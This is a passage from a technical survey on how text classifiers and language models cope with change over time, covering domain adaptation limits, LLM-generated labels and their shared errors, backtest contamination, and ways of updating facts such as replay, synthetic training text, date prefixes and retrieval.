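Zhao and colleagues' limit applies when the class proportions in the old and new data are at least as far apart as the features, both measured by Jensen–Shannon distance. For the vaccine tweets with perfectly matched features, it gives only about 8%, compared with 43% from direct counting. They acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest, but it also covers partial matching and rises as the features become more alike.

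Matching can fail even when class proportions are equal. In another of their examples, old texts are numbers from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. New texts are numbers from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. Half of each group is positive, and a classifier that predicts positive between −0.5 and 1.5 gets everything right. An encoder could match the groups by adding 1 to every old number and subtracting 1 from every new one, so that both run from 0 to 1. The old texts are then positive above 0.5 and the new ones below it, so any classifier that labels all the old texts correctly gets every new one wrong.

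Zhao and colleagues also ran adversarial training on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. In the four transfers they show, accuracy on the target images rose quickly during the first 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the source images kept rising. Stopping when target accuracy peaked would have kept the benefit, but a developer needs target labels to identify that point.

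*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match features overall "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. It proposes matching features within each class instead. For example, old complaints would be matched with new complaints even if complaints had become more or less common. But without new labels, a developer has to infer which new texts belong to each class, or at least how common each class is, and that requires another assumption.

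### Tests on dated text

*Back to the Future* (Bjerva, Kouw and Augenstein, 2019) tested subspace alignment on features from a frozen BERT. One task was to predict from a paper's abstract whether a major conference had accepted it. The classifier trained on one year's papers and predicted the next year's, from 2010 to 2017. Its accuracy averaged 53.8% without alignment and 52.1% with it.

The average hides large swings. Alignment raised accuracy from 58.8% to 76.3% for 2013, but lowered it from 55.9% to 14.7% for 2011. Reversing every prediction for 2011 would have given 85% accuracy, so alignment had probably matched one year's accepted papers with the other's rejected ones. (The result is what 5 correct answers out of 34 would give, so the test set may have been very small.)

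When Bjerva and colleagues used 10 labelled papers per class from the test year to align each class separately, average accuracy rose to 68.1%. This supports the idea that mismatched classes were the problem. Aligning this way also beat training on all the labelled papers from the test year, which gave only 57.5%, so the comparison models were weak and the size of the gain is uncertain. Alignment without new labels did not help with the other two tasks, finding names in tweets and classifying reactions to rumours, and the rumour scores did not change at all.

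Earlier work with less capable text representations had more encouraging results. Huang and Paul (2018), in *Examining Temporality in Document Classification*, reported that a standard domain adaptation method improved classifiers whose performance varied by season and year. In *Neural Temporality Adaptation for Document Classification*, Huang and Paul (2019) combined diachronic word embeddings, which let a word's numerical representation change between periods, with a classifier designed to account for time. This made results more stable on six collections of text. Language models such as BERT already adjust a word's representation to the sentence around it, so these gains may not carry over to them.

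In tests by Chuang et al., full adversarial training closed only 6% to 17% of the gap for BERT. He et al. note that single-step adaptation methods, including adversarial training, get much worse as the difference between the two collections grows.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea on five collections of dated data. They looked for features that had stayed useful throughout the training years, hoping these would remain useful later, rather than matching old data to new. They divided the training years into overlapping windows and used three methods to make a model work across all of them. CORAL matched features across windows, GroupDRO minimised the loss on the worst window, and IRM was meant to find features for which the same classifier would be best in every window.

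Two of the collections contained text. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, assigned *HuffPost* headlines to 11 news categories, with training data from 2012–2015 and test data from 2016–2018. It also assigned scientific paper titles to 172 subject categories, with training data from 2007–2016 and test data from 2017–2022. The table gives average accuracy in the test years.

| Training method | News headlines | Paper titles |
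|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on old labels | 70.4% | 45.9% |
| CORAL | 70.1% | 42.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 35.8% |
| Old labels in order of date | 69.6% | 50.3% |
| Labels from all years | 78.1% | 52.1% |

None of the three methods improved on ordinary training. They barely changed accuracy on the headlines and lowered it on the titles by 4 to 10 points. Features that work equally well for papers from 2007 and 2016 may leave out what was distinctive about 2016, the year closest to the test years.

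Training on the old labels in order of date did much better on the titles, closing 71% of the gap. Yao and colleagues explain that this favours the last few years of training data. The effect is similar to weighting recent examples more heavily, and the method requires no new text. However, it slightly lowered accuracy on the headlines.

The gaps in the table may be unusually large because Yao and colleagues chose the dividing year that produced the biggest drop in accuracy. The training data for the last row may also have included some of the test items, which would inflate that row's results.

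One result was more favourable to matching. On hospital records made up of diagnosis and treatment codes, CORAL raised the score for predicting deaths from 72.9 with ordinary training to 78.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the score for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs. On the same hospital's data, CORAL lowered accuracy in predicting readmissions from 61.3% to 57.3%.

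Wild-Time shows that a model's features can be stable across past years without helping it in later ones. None of these methods used unlabelled text from the test years, so the paper does not show how well they would do with it.

### Two worlds with the same data

A more basic limit applies to every method that uses only old labels and unlabelled new text. Two worlds could have the same old texts, the same gold labels for those texts and the same new texts, but different correct labels for 20% of the new texts.

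A method receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier. On each disputed text, that classifier can be right in one world at most. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore satisfy

error in world 1 + error in world 2 ≥ 20%

and at least one of them is 10% or more. Choosing labels at random does not avoid this, because the same limit then applies to the average error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove their impossibility theorems.

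A change in moderation policy is a realistic example. Suppose a platform has allowed crude insults against politicians, which make up 2,000 of its 10,000 new posts. In one scenario, the platform keeps this rule. In the other, it has just banned such insults, but users still write the same posts. A classifier that follows the old rule makes no mistakes on these insults in the first scenario and 2,000 in the second. A classifier that flags half of them makes 1,000 mistakes in either scenario.

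Neither more unlabelled posts nor a better language model trained on them would help. A model retrained on new gold labels could learn the new rule from examples, and anyone who read the new policy's announcement would know it immediately.

The argument limits only what a method can guarantee, so unlabelled text can still be useful. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably reduces the number of old labels a method needs. These settings require strong assumptions about how the two periods are related, and those assumptions rule out one of the two worlds in advance.

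New text can also help when a change in meaning leaves traces. If a neutral name for a group becomes a slur, it may start to appear beside other insults, and members of the group may object to it. The new texts would then differ between a world in which the word has become offensive and one in which it has not. (Changed facts often leave even clearer traces, because new documents may state the new answer outright.)

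Continued pre-training on such posts could bring the word's representation closer to those of known slurs. Fine-tuning on the old labels would work against this, because annotators had marked posts containing the word as harmless. Some posts would be ambiguous even to a model that had learned the new meaning. Members of the group might use the word among themselves, or people might quote it to complain about it. Whether those posts break the rules depends on a decision by the platform, which the posts may never mention.

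## Using a newer model, as the base or as the labeller

A developer can fine-tune a newer model on the old labels or have a large language model label the new text. Both methods can add knowledge that is missing from the old labels and the unlabelled text. A newer model may already have learned current names and slang in pre-training, and the developer can write a new moderation rule into a language model's instructions even if the posts never mention it. Labelling with a large model resembles self-labelling, except that the labels come from a different and usually much stronger model.

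### A newer base model with the old labels

Replacing the base model needs no new method, because the developer fine-tunes the newer model on the same gold labels as before. The table compares this with keeping the old model and buying new labels, using Agarwal and Nenkova's F1 scores on the last test period of three tasks. Old labels come from the first period, and new labels come from the period just before the test.

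| Task | GloVe: old labels | GloVe: new labels | BERT: old labels | BERT: new labels | RoBERTa: old labels | RoBERTa: new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, 2019 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment, 2016–2018 | 42.8 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| News section, 2002–2004 | 68.4 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

On the 2019 tweets, RoBERTa with labels from 2014 scored 77.8, while GloVe with labels from 2018 scored 63.0. Compared with GloVe trained on the 2014 labels, using the 2018 labels added 8.9 points and switching to RoBERTa added 23.7. That change of model is an extreme upgrade, because GloVe supplies only fixed word vectors, and the network that uses them has to learn almost everything else from the labelled examples.

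Moving from BERT to RoBERTa is closer to a routine upgrade, and how much it helped depended on the task. It raised scores more than new labels did on named entities (6.1 points against 4.5), nearly as much on sentiment (8.0 against 9.3), and only a third as much on news sections (3.9 against 11.9). New labels still helped after the upgrade, adding 2.2 points on named entities, 5.0 on sentiment and 8.4 on news sections.

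Upgrading to a much larger model can outweigh new labels by a wider margin. On the vaccine tweets, an 11-billion-parameter model with old labels beat a BERT retrained on new ones.

### What makes the newer model better

RoBERTa differs from GloVe in design, size, amount of pre-training text and the dates of that text, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Size clearly mattered, since with 2014 labels RoBERTa scored 67.2 on the 2019 tweets with 82 million parameters, 73.6 with 125 million and 77.8 with 355 million. The large versions of RoBERTa and BERT have about the same number of parameters, so size does not explain RoBERTa's lead over BERT. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT, and on more recent text, so its advantage could come from either.

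To isolate the effect of the pre-training date, researchers have to pre-train models that differ in nothing else. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, rebuilt one web collection from copies of the web made in different years and pre-trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then fine-tuned the models on the same labelled examples from five of the tasks that Luu and colleagues had assembled. Models did worse when their pre-training text was older or newer than the test text, and fine-tuning did not remove the difference. The effect was stronger at 1.5 billion parameters than at 20 million.

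A recent pre-training date helps but does not make up for old labels. Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared models pre-trained on text that covered the test period with models whose pre-training text ended earlier. If recent pre-training could replace recent labels, the up-to-date models should have gained less than the older ones from training on labels from the test period. On topic classification they gained more (2.0% against 0.6%). The gains were almost equal for finding names (3.5% and 3.8%) and for deciding what a name refers to (2.1% and 1.9%). The models also differed in design, so only the lack of a clear pattern is informative.

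The date effect can mislead a developer choosing between base models. The only gold labels available are for old text, where an older model has an advantage because its pre-training data matches the period. A newer model could score slightly lower on that test and still be the better choice for new text.

### Contamination by later training data

Developers often estimate how well old labels will last by running a backtest, in which they fine-tune a model on labels from one past period and test it on data from a later one. The result is probably too optimistic if the model's pre-training text covers the test period. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a 2025 model on labels from 2018 and tests it on posts from 2020, the model has already been trained on text about the pandemic.

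Pre-training that covers the target period is an advantage when the model is in use, but it means that test results from that period can't be used to predict performance on periods the pre-training doesn't cover. If the test set is public, the model's training data may also include the test items with their labels. High scores could then reflect memorization, even on texts from the target period.

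One way to keep later information out of a backtest is to use a model trained only on text from before a fixed date. Drinkall and colleagues pre-trained a separate small model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using news and Wikipedia articles as they stood at the end of that year. The models' average scores on five general tests stayed between 48.4 and 49.0, so differences between them on text from a particular period are more likely to come from their training data than from their general ability. Each model has 117 million parameters, which makes them far too small to stand in for current models.

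Even models with strict training cutoffs can pick up clues about dates. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) compares models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2024. It splits every year into separate digits because the original vocabulary stored 2008 and 2015 as single tokens but 2019 and 2024 as two, a difference a model could have used to infer a text's age. In one set of its models, each year's model continues training from the previous year's, so the 2024 model has been trained on more text as well as newer text.

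The alternative is to test a current model only on text written after its training data ended. That requires knowing the cutoff, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that cutoffs often differ from release dates and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. Developers should therefore leave a margin after the official date.

### How a language model labels new text

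The full procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes instructions that define each label, say what it includes and excludes, and settle doubtful cases.
2. The developer may add a few gold examples to the prompt.
3. The language model labels each new text, once or several times. Other models may label the same texts.
4. The developer keeps the texts on which the labels agree.
5. A smaller student model trains on those labels and takes over the work.

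The developer can also stop after the third step and use the large model's labels directly. Training a small student classifier is useful when there is a lot of text to label. At $0.001 per label, labelling a million posts a day with the large model would cost $1,000 a day, whereas the student can run on the developer's own hardware.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) measured how much clear instructions matter. Three human coders and 13 language models decided whether passages described the domestic politics of an adversary state. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers added clearer definitions, exclusions and advice on mixed cases. Several models then agreed with the humans almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, but two small models did worse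 with the longer instructions.

Old gold examples can show conventions that the instructions leave out, but examples from before a policy change can also bring back the outdated rule. A developer who knows the new rule should check the examples against it.

A model can also be prompted to list all plausible labels for a text instead of choosing one. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) tested this on classifying questions by the type of answer they ask for. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave about two candidates per question, and the right label was among them 90% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 1.4 candidates and included the right label 96% of the time. The model trained on these candidates then has to learn which one is right.

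**Filtering.** If a share *p* of the models assigns a label to a text, 2p(1 − p) measures their disagreement. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On tasks where the human coders were fairly consistent, Nakamura and colleagues found average disagreement of 0.075 for texts on which the humans were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they were divided. Disagreement between models is therefore an easily computed sign that a text is ambiguous. However, discarding the texts on which models disagree may remove new kinds of text, as a confidence threshold can in self-labelling.

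**Training the student.** Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the student's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + average of KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

P stands for the correct label probabilities, P_S for the labeller's and P̂ for the student's. KL measures the extra loss from using one set of probabilities in place of another. The last term shrinks as the student trains on more labelled text, but the first does not. If 10% of posts of a certain kind are hateful and the labeller marks 40% of them as hateful, the first term is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.23, however many posts the labeller processes.

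### Where machine labels go wrong

A capable model can still apply a different definition than the developer intends. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on finding tweets that reported a specific threat. The models found only 39% to 63% of the relevant tweets in a set of tweets published in 2018, whose annotators had used a label called "threat". They found 79% to 94% in tweets that the researchers had annotated with their own, matching definition. The researchers suspect that some of the older "threats" were too vague to fit their instructions.

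Specialised labellers can have fixed categories of their own. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested several safety models on human labels to choose a labeller. The best, with 8 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of only 0.517. A version with 1 billion parameters almost never used the categories for self-harm and sensitive information, so a student trained on its labels would have few examples of either to learn from.

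The wording of the prompt can change the labels as much as the choice of model. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German comments for hostility towards immigrants. When asked for a single overall judgement, the model marked 30.2% as hostile. When asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, it marked 21.8%. Human annotators answering the same two questions marked 21.7% of the test comments as hostile. With the single question, the model often treated complaints about welfare or the economy as hostility.

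The labeller also has its own knowledge cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests language models on notable events, found that accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' training data ends, and that most models refused to answer more often. A labeller whose training data lacks a new politician or code word may mislabel a post just as the old classifier does, although retrieved documents can supply some of the missing facts.

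A later training cutoff does not guarantee that a model can use the newer material it was trained on. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell real citations from invented ones. Qwen3-235B, with a cutoff of June 2025, was still among the models that most often flagged real citations to recent papers as invented. *Asking For An Old Friend* cites experiments in which newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release.

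### Why several labellers may not help

As in self-labelling, a majority vote can correct random errors but not systematic ones. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

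Choosing better models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. More elaborate voting methods estimate each annotator's reliability, but *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that the standard ones assume annotators err independently given the true label. Models with similar training data violate that assumption.

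Shared errors also make agreement between models look like accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Llama's labels had an average F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but 0.44 against labels from human crowdworkers.

Hakimi and colleagues found a systematic error of this kind in comments about border control. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, each tested in two configurations, flagged these comments as hostile at rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than humans did. Keeping only the labels on which the two models agreed would have left many of these errors in the training data. Few comments were about border control, so the errors hardly affected the overall scores, but a sudden debate about borders could change that.

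### Machine labels compared with human labels

Two studies from 2026 compared small classifiers trained on machine labels with small classifiers trained on human labels from the same recent period. The classifiers trained on human labels correspond to gold retraining on new labels only, in the terms used for other methods.

Kurniawan and colleagues collected tweets from 112 cybersecurity accounts between November 2024 and January 2025. Two experts labelled 2,000 of them, and the researchers dropped the 103 on which the experts disagreed. That left 1,497 tweets for training and 400 for testing. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, labelled another 11,451 tweets.

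Hakimi and colleagues used comments posted from January 2024 to September 2025 on the TikTok accounts of six German parties. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for training, with one worker per comment, and another 1,200 for development and testing, with three or six per comment. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled 24,774 comments for training. Each study fine-tuned four small language models on each set of labels. The table gives average scores calculated from the published results, using F1 for the relevant class on tweets and macro F1 on comments.

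| Text and labeller | Human labels | Machine labels, same number | Machine labels, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tweets, Llama 3.3 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| TikTok comments, GPT-5.2 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| TikTok comments, Qwen3.5 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

In both studies, using more machine labels made up for some or all of their lower quality. On the tweets, human labels still gave better results with less than a seventh as many examples, and adding all the machine labels to the human ones lowered the average from 94.7 to 93.8. On the comments, three of the four classifiers did better with GPT-5.2's full set of labels than with the human labels.

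The quality of the human labels may explain much of this difference. The cybersecurity labels came from pairs of experts who agreed, while each TikTok training label was one crowdworker's opinion on a question that often divides people. Machine labels are more likely to be better than hurried or inconsistent annotation than to be better than careful expert work. Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that, across 14 political science tasks, recent models agreed with three doctoral students much more than crowdworkers did.

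Classifiers with equal scores can also make different kinds of errors. On the TikTok comments, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their mistakes. The share was 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would miss more of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on model labels.

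Smaller labellers can do much worse. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Task | Gold labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| Political manifestos | 79.4 | 60.6 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.2 | 56.5 |

The losses were greatest on tasks with rare classes, which both the labeller and the student handled poorly. Predictions also became less stable across training runs. On the manifestos, five runs gave the same prediction for 82% of texts with gold labels but for only 30% with machine labels. The good result on film reviews may be partly due to contamination, because that data set has been public since 2011.

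### How much is known about later text

None of these studies isolates the effect of time. They don't test a source-only model, so we don't know how much of the gap between an old model and one retrained on human labels was closed. On the cybersecurity tweets, training on machine labels scored 1.8 points below training on human labels. That would close about 82% of the gap if an old classifier had scored 10 points below retraining on human labels, but only about 39% if it had scored 3 points below.

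The cybersecurity tweets come closest to testing labellers on text too recent to be in their training data. Two of the three candidate labellers were small versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *TiEBe* lists cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and July 2024 for GPT-4.1, both before the first tweet. These two labellers reached F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.91 on the new tweets, higher than on either of two older public collections. They could evidently still label tweets about new threats, perhaps because a tweet that names a vulnerability usually makes clear that it is one. But the older collections used other definitions, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of the labellers' age. Kurniawan and colleagues do not state a cutoff for Llama 3.3, the labeller they chose.

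*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) comes closer to holding the task constant. A language model's labels matched human ones on 86.4% of an existing hate speech collection and on 87.6% of 900 new texts. Other language models wrote the new texts, so these contain little of the slang and code words that people invent to avoid moderation. A better-controlled experiment would have the same people label human-written posts from before and after the labelling model's training cutoff, using the same instructions, and include a classifier trained on the earlier labels.

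### What machine labels cost

The 3,800 human labels for the TikTok comments cost $316, or about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for $28, or about a tenth of a cent per label, after another model had selected the relevant comments for $6. Kurniawan and colleagues paid less than $0.70 in total to test three labellers and label 11,451 tweets.

The price of labelling with a model depends heavily on the model and the length of its reasoning. Assuming 10,000 tokens per example, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a price per example of at most $0.0025 for a model on the researchers' own hardware and $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The GPT-5.2 Pro figure is close to what the study paid for labels from three crowdworkers.

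Human labels can also cost more than their listed price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers charged about $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers. The paper also warns against treating the fee for a commercial model as the whole cost of machine annotation, since running models on a university cluster would have cost more. Hakimi and colleagues' figure of $28 likewise leaves out the cost of having people label 1,200 comments to develop and test the classifiers.

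## Learning changed facts from new documents

A language model answers factual questions from what it learned in training, so some of its answers become wrong when the world changes. New unlabelled text is more useful for updating facts than for classification, because it often states the new answer. For example, news articles almost always name a new office-holder.

In February 2018, Jerome Powell succeeded Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve. A model whose training text ends in 2017 will answer "Yellen" when asked who chairs it, and thousands of articles from 2018 could correct that answer. But the model should still answer "Yellen" to a question about 2016. A model that answers questions therefore has to keep the old fact and learn when it stopped being true, unlike a classifier that will only see new text, which can forget an outdated rule.

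### Next-word training on new documents

The simplest method is to continue pre-training on articles from 2018. Each time an article mentions "Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell", a training step makes "Jerome Powell" more likely after "Federal Reserve chair" and "Janet Yellen" less likely. The developer can update all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022), in *StreamingQA*, tested learning from new documents with questions about the news of 2020. They trained a model with 448 million parameters on articles from 2007 to 2019, then updated it with each month's articles from 2020. They also trained a model from scratch on all the articles. Both learned to answer questions from the same examples, none later than 2019. Scores rose with each monthly update, mainly because the model did better on recent events. The updated model still fell short of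 the one trained from scratch, but each update took 95% fewer training steps.

Facts that few documents mention are hard to learn this way. For example, the new director of a small museum may appear in only one article. Without access to documents, the models scored about 10 F1 points higher on questions containing frequently mentioned names than on those with rare ones.

Models also differ in how much they learn. In 2026 experiments by Öncel and colleagues, macro F1 on questions about later events rose by 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and by 0.07 for a small Gemma model, but fell slightly for the smallest Llama model. Models already trained on more text per parameter tended to gain less, but six models are too few to establish the cause.

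It is unclear how much of the gain came from reading the answers, since only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text. When Öncel and colleagues tested the models on questions from pages published after the training text ended, F1 still rose by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.043 on the main set of later questions. Background knowledge may explain this, since a model that knows Powell chairs the Federal Reserve can better guess the answer to a question about its next decision. The test is therefore better evidence that a model is more up to date overall than that it has learned a particular fact.

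### Replay and the balance between learning and forgetting

Training on new text changes weights that also store older facts. OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true-or-false questions about earlier events and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Larger training steps increased both kinds of change. The net gain was greatest with medium-sized steps, because the models learned little with very small steps and forgot too much with very large ones.

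Replay, which mixes old text into the new, reduces forgetting but also brings back old answers. Suppose every month's text contains the same number of undated sentences naming the chair of the Federal Reserve, and the archive starts with Yellen's first month in office. She served for 48 months. In the first month under Powell, his name appears in:

- all of these sentences if the model trains only on new text
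- half of them if half the text is new and the rest comes equally from earlier months
- about 2% of them if every month so far supplies an equal share

After a year, the last two figures are 59% and 20%. Next-word training pushes the model's probabilities towards these proportions, so a model that gives every month equal weight may keep answering "Yellen" for years.

Li and colleagues compared these options in the monthly updates of their 3-billion-parameter model. They measured factual knowledge by testing how well the model predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia passages, separating passages that had changed since the previous version from unchanged ones. This test extends TemporalWiki, a 2022 benchmark that covered only four months.

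The table shows how much higher the loss was than that of a model trained once on text from all the months. Lower values are better, and 0.08 means that perplexity was about 8% higher.

| Training text | Web text, earlier months | Web text, current month | Changed facts, current month | Unchanged facts, earlier months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| New only, with shrinking training steps | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
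| Half new, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Equal share from every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.013 |

On web text, replay removed nearly all the forgetting. Giving every month an equal share made the model worse at current text and at facts that had changed, as the Powell example would suggest.

For facts in Wikipedia, however, gradually reducing the size of the training steps worked better than either form of replay, even on unchanged facts from earlier months. One likely reason is that later web pages keep repeating lasting facts. Even without replay, the model sometimes predicted a month's Wikipedia facts best several years after training on that month's web text. Replay may therefore matter most for facts that people have stopped writing about.

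### Machine-written questions and paraphrases

When only a few documents state a new fact, a developer can have a language model rewrite them in many ways and write questions and answers about them, then train the model being updated on all of this text. From one article about Powell's appointment, the first model might write a short profile of Powell, an account of the handover, and questions such as "Who succeeded Janet Yellen at the Federal Reserve?" The training text then states the fact in many wordings, some of them close to what users will ask.

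The generated questions should include dates, because a training pair such as "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" and "Powell" will eventually become wrong. An error in the generated data can do more damage than an error in a single article, because the model may train on many versions of it.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with retrieval, which gives the model relevant passages along with each question. They had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters write up to 700 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 stories from a reading test, about 400 times the stories' length. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on that text, with 10% ordinary web text mixed in as replay.

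With training on questions alone or rewritten documents alone, accuracy leveled off 4.6% below that of retrieval, in relative terms. With an equal mixture of the two, accuracy kept improving and reached 67.0%, which was 2.6% above retrieval. Han and colleagues then told the generator to focus each rewritten document on a particular question, which made the documents more varied and increased the lead to 4.4%.

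Questions and documents seem to teach a model different things. Training on rewritten stories mixed with unrelated questions about medical records gave better results than training on the rewritten stories alone. Han and colleagues conclude that questions teach a model how to recall facts, while documents mainly supply the facts. Questions about the stories themselves helped even more, so they must also have taught some of the content. Training gave poor results when the answers didn't include a short explanation.

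The method needs a lot of synthetic text. Han and colleagues estimate that matching retrieval takes synthetic text 102 times as long as the original documents for a 14-billion-parameter model, and 813 times as long for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In one of its tests, *SPA* (2026) used about 350 times the length of the source documents. Producing that much text is feasible for a company handbook but expensive for a year of news.

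In an earlier method that doesn't use the questions, a language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document and then writes about how they are related. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on this text raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 39.5% to 56.2%. This was more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave.

These results show that models can learn new facts from a small set of documents, but not that they can replace old facts this way. Learning about Powell requires a model to unlearn an earlier answer, which learning a new story does not. The earlier answer may persist, as knowledge of later leaders did when Drinkall and colleagues trained models further on older text.

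### Marking text with its date

Dates can show a model that two conflicting answers belong to different times. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, put the year of publication in front of each training text, such as "year: 2018". The model then learns to predict an answer y from both the text x and its date t:

loss = −log p(y | t, x)

Adding a year prefix changes the training text but not the model's design. Training on a sentence that names Yellen and has the prefix "year: 2016" can raise the probability of her name more after that prefix than after "year: 2019".

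Dhingra and colleagues trained two T5 models, each with 737 million parameters, on news from 2010 to 2018, one with dates and one without. They had both models complete statements about facts that change over time, such as who leads a government or which team an athlete plays for. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without dates predicted "Yellen" and the model with dates predicted "Powell". For the head of the British government in 2011, the model without dates predicted "Theresa May", who took office only in 2016, while the model with dates correctly predicted "David Cameron".

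Dates improved average F1 slightly, from 28.1 to 29.6 on questions about the training years and from 19.8 to 22.2 on questions about 2019 and 2020. No model predicted the new answer when a fact changed after the training years. Dates only helped the model keep giving the latest answer it had learned, which was often still correct.

Dates greatly reduced the training needed for an update, though. Dhingra and colleagues trained both models further on a mixture of news from 2019 and earlier years. The model without dates improved on 2019 but got worse on earlier years. With equal parts new and old text, the dated model needed only 10,000 more training steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000, and its performance on earlier years dropped very little.

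The method can fail when a text's publication date differs from the date of the facts in it. For example, a 2019 article might look back on Yellen's decisions, and its label would then link her to the wrong year. A year that the model never saw in training also carries no real information. In an example from Ninalga, a sentiment classifier trained on tweets up to 2021 gave a tweet a score of 0.510, just above the cut-off for positive. Changing the year in front of the tweet to 2023 lowered the score to 0.495, which changed the classification to negative, although the classifier had no evidence about how people wrote in 2023.

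Users also often ask questions without giving a date, so the model has to assume one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the year that models treat as the present from the verb tenses they prefer. Two small Llama 3.2 models with training data up to December 2023 behaved as if it were 2022, and RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model, with data up to June 2023, as if it were 2021. A model could therefore have learned that Powell had taken over and still answer as if the change had not happened. Adding today's date to every question is a simple precaution.

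Faro and colleagues also kept periods apart, but did so by combining models trained on separate two-year slices of text. For a question about a given year, their system excludes every model trained on later text. Powell's appointment then cannot affect an answer about 2016, but the system has to store and run several models.

### Retrieving documents for each question

Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. The developer divides new documents into passages and stores them in a search index. When a user asks a question, the system finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses them to answer. To update the system after Powell's appointment, the developer only has to add the new articles to the index.

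Liška and colleagues found that adding articles from 2020 to the index brought most of the improvement on recent questions, with almost no forgetting. When the search component could use the dates of questions and articles, the right article appeared among the top 20 results for 57% of recent questions, compared with 43% without dates. Dates did not help on questions about the more distant past, perhaps because the search component confused the date a question was asked with the date it was about.

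An index that keeps old articles will also return outdated ones. A search for the chair of the Federal Reserve could return a 2016 article that names Yellen and matches the question perfectly. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH* with facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. They gave models today's date and each document's date, and told them to prefer current information. Adding an outdated passage to a current one still lowered scores by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, models often gave confident wrong answers. With no relevant passages, they tended to answer "I don't know".

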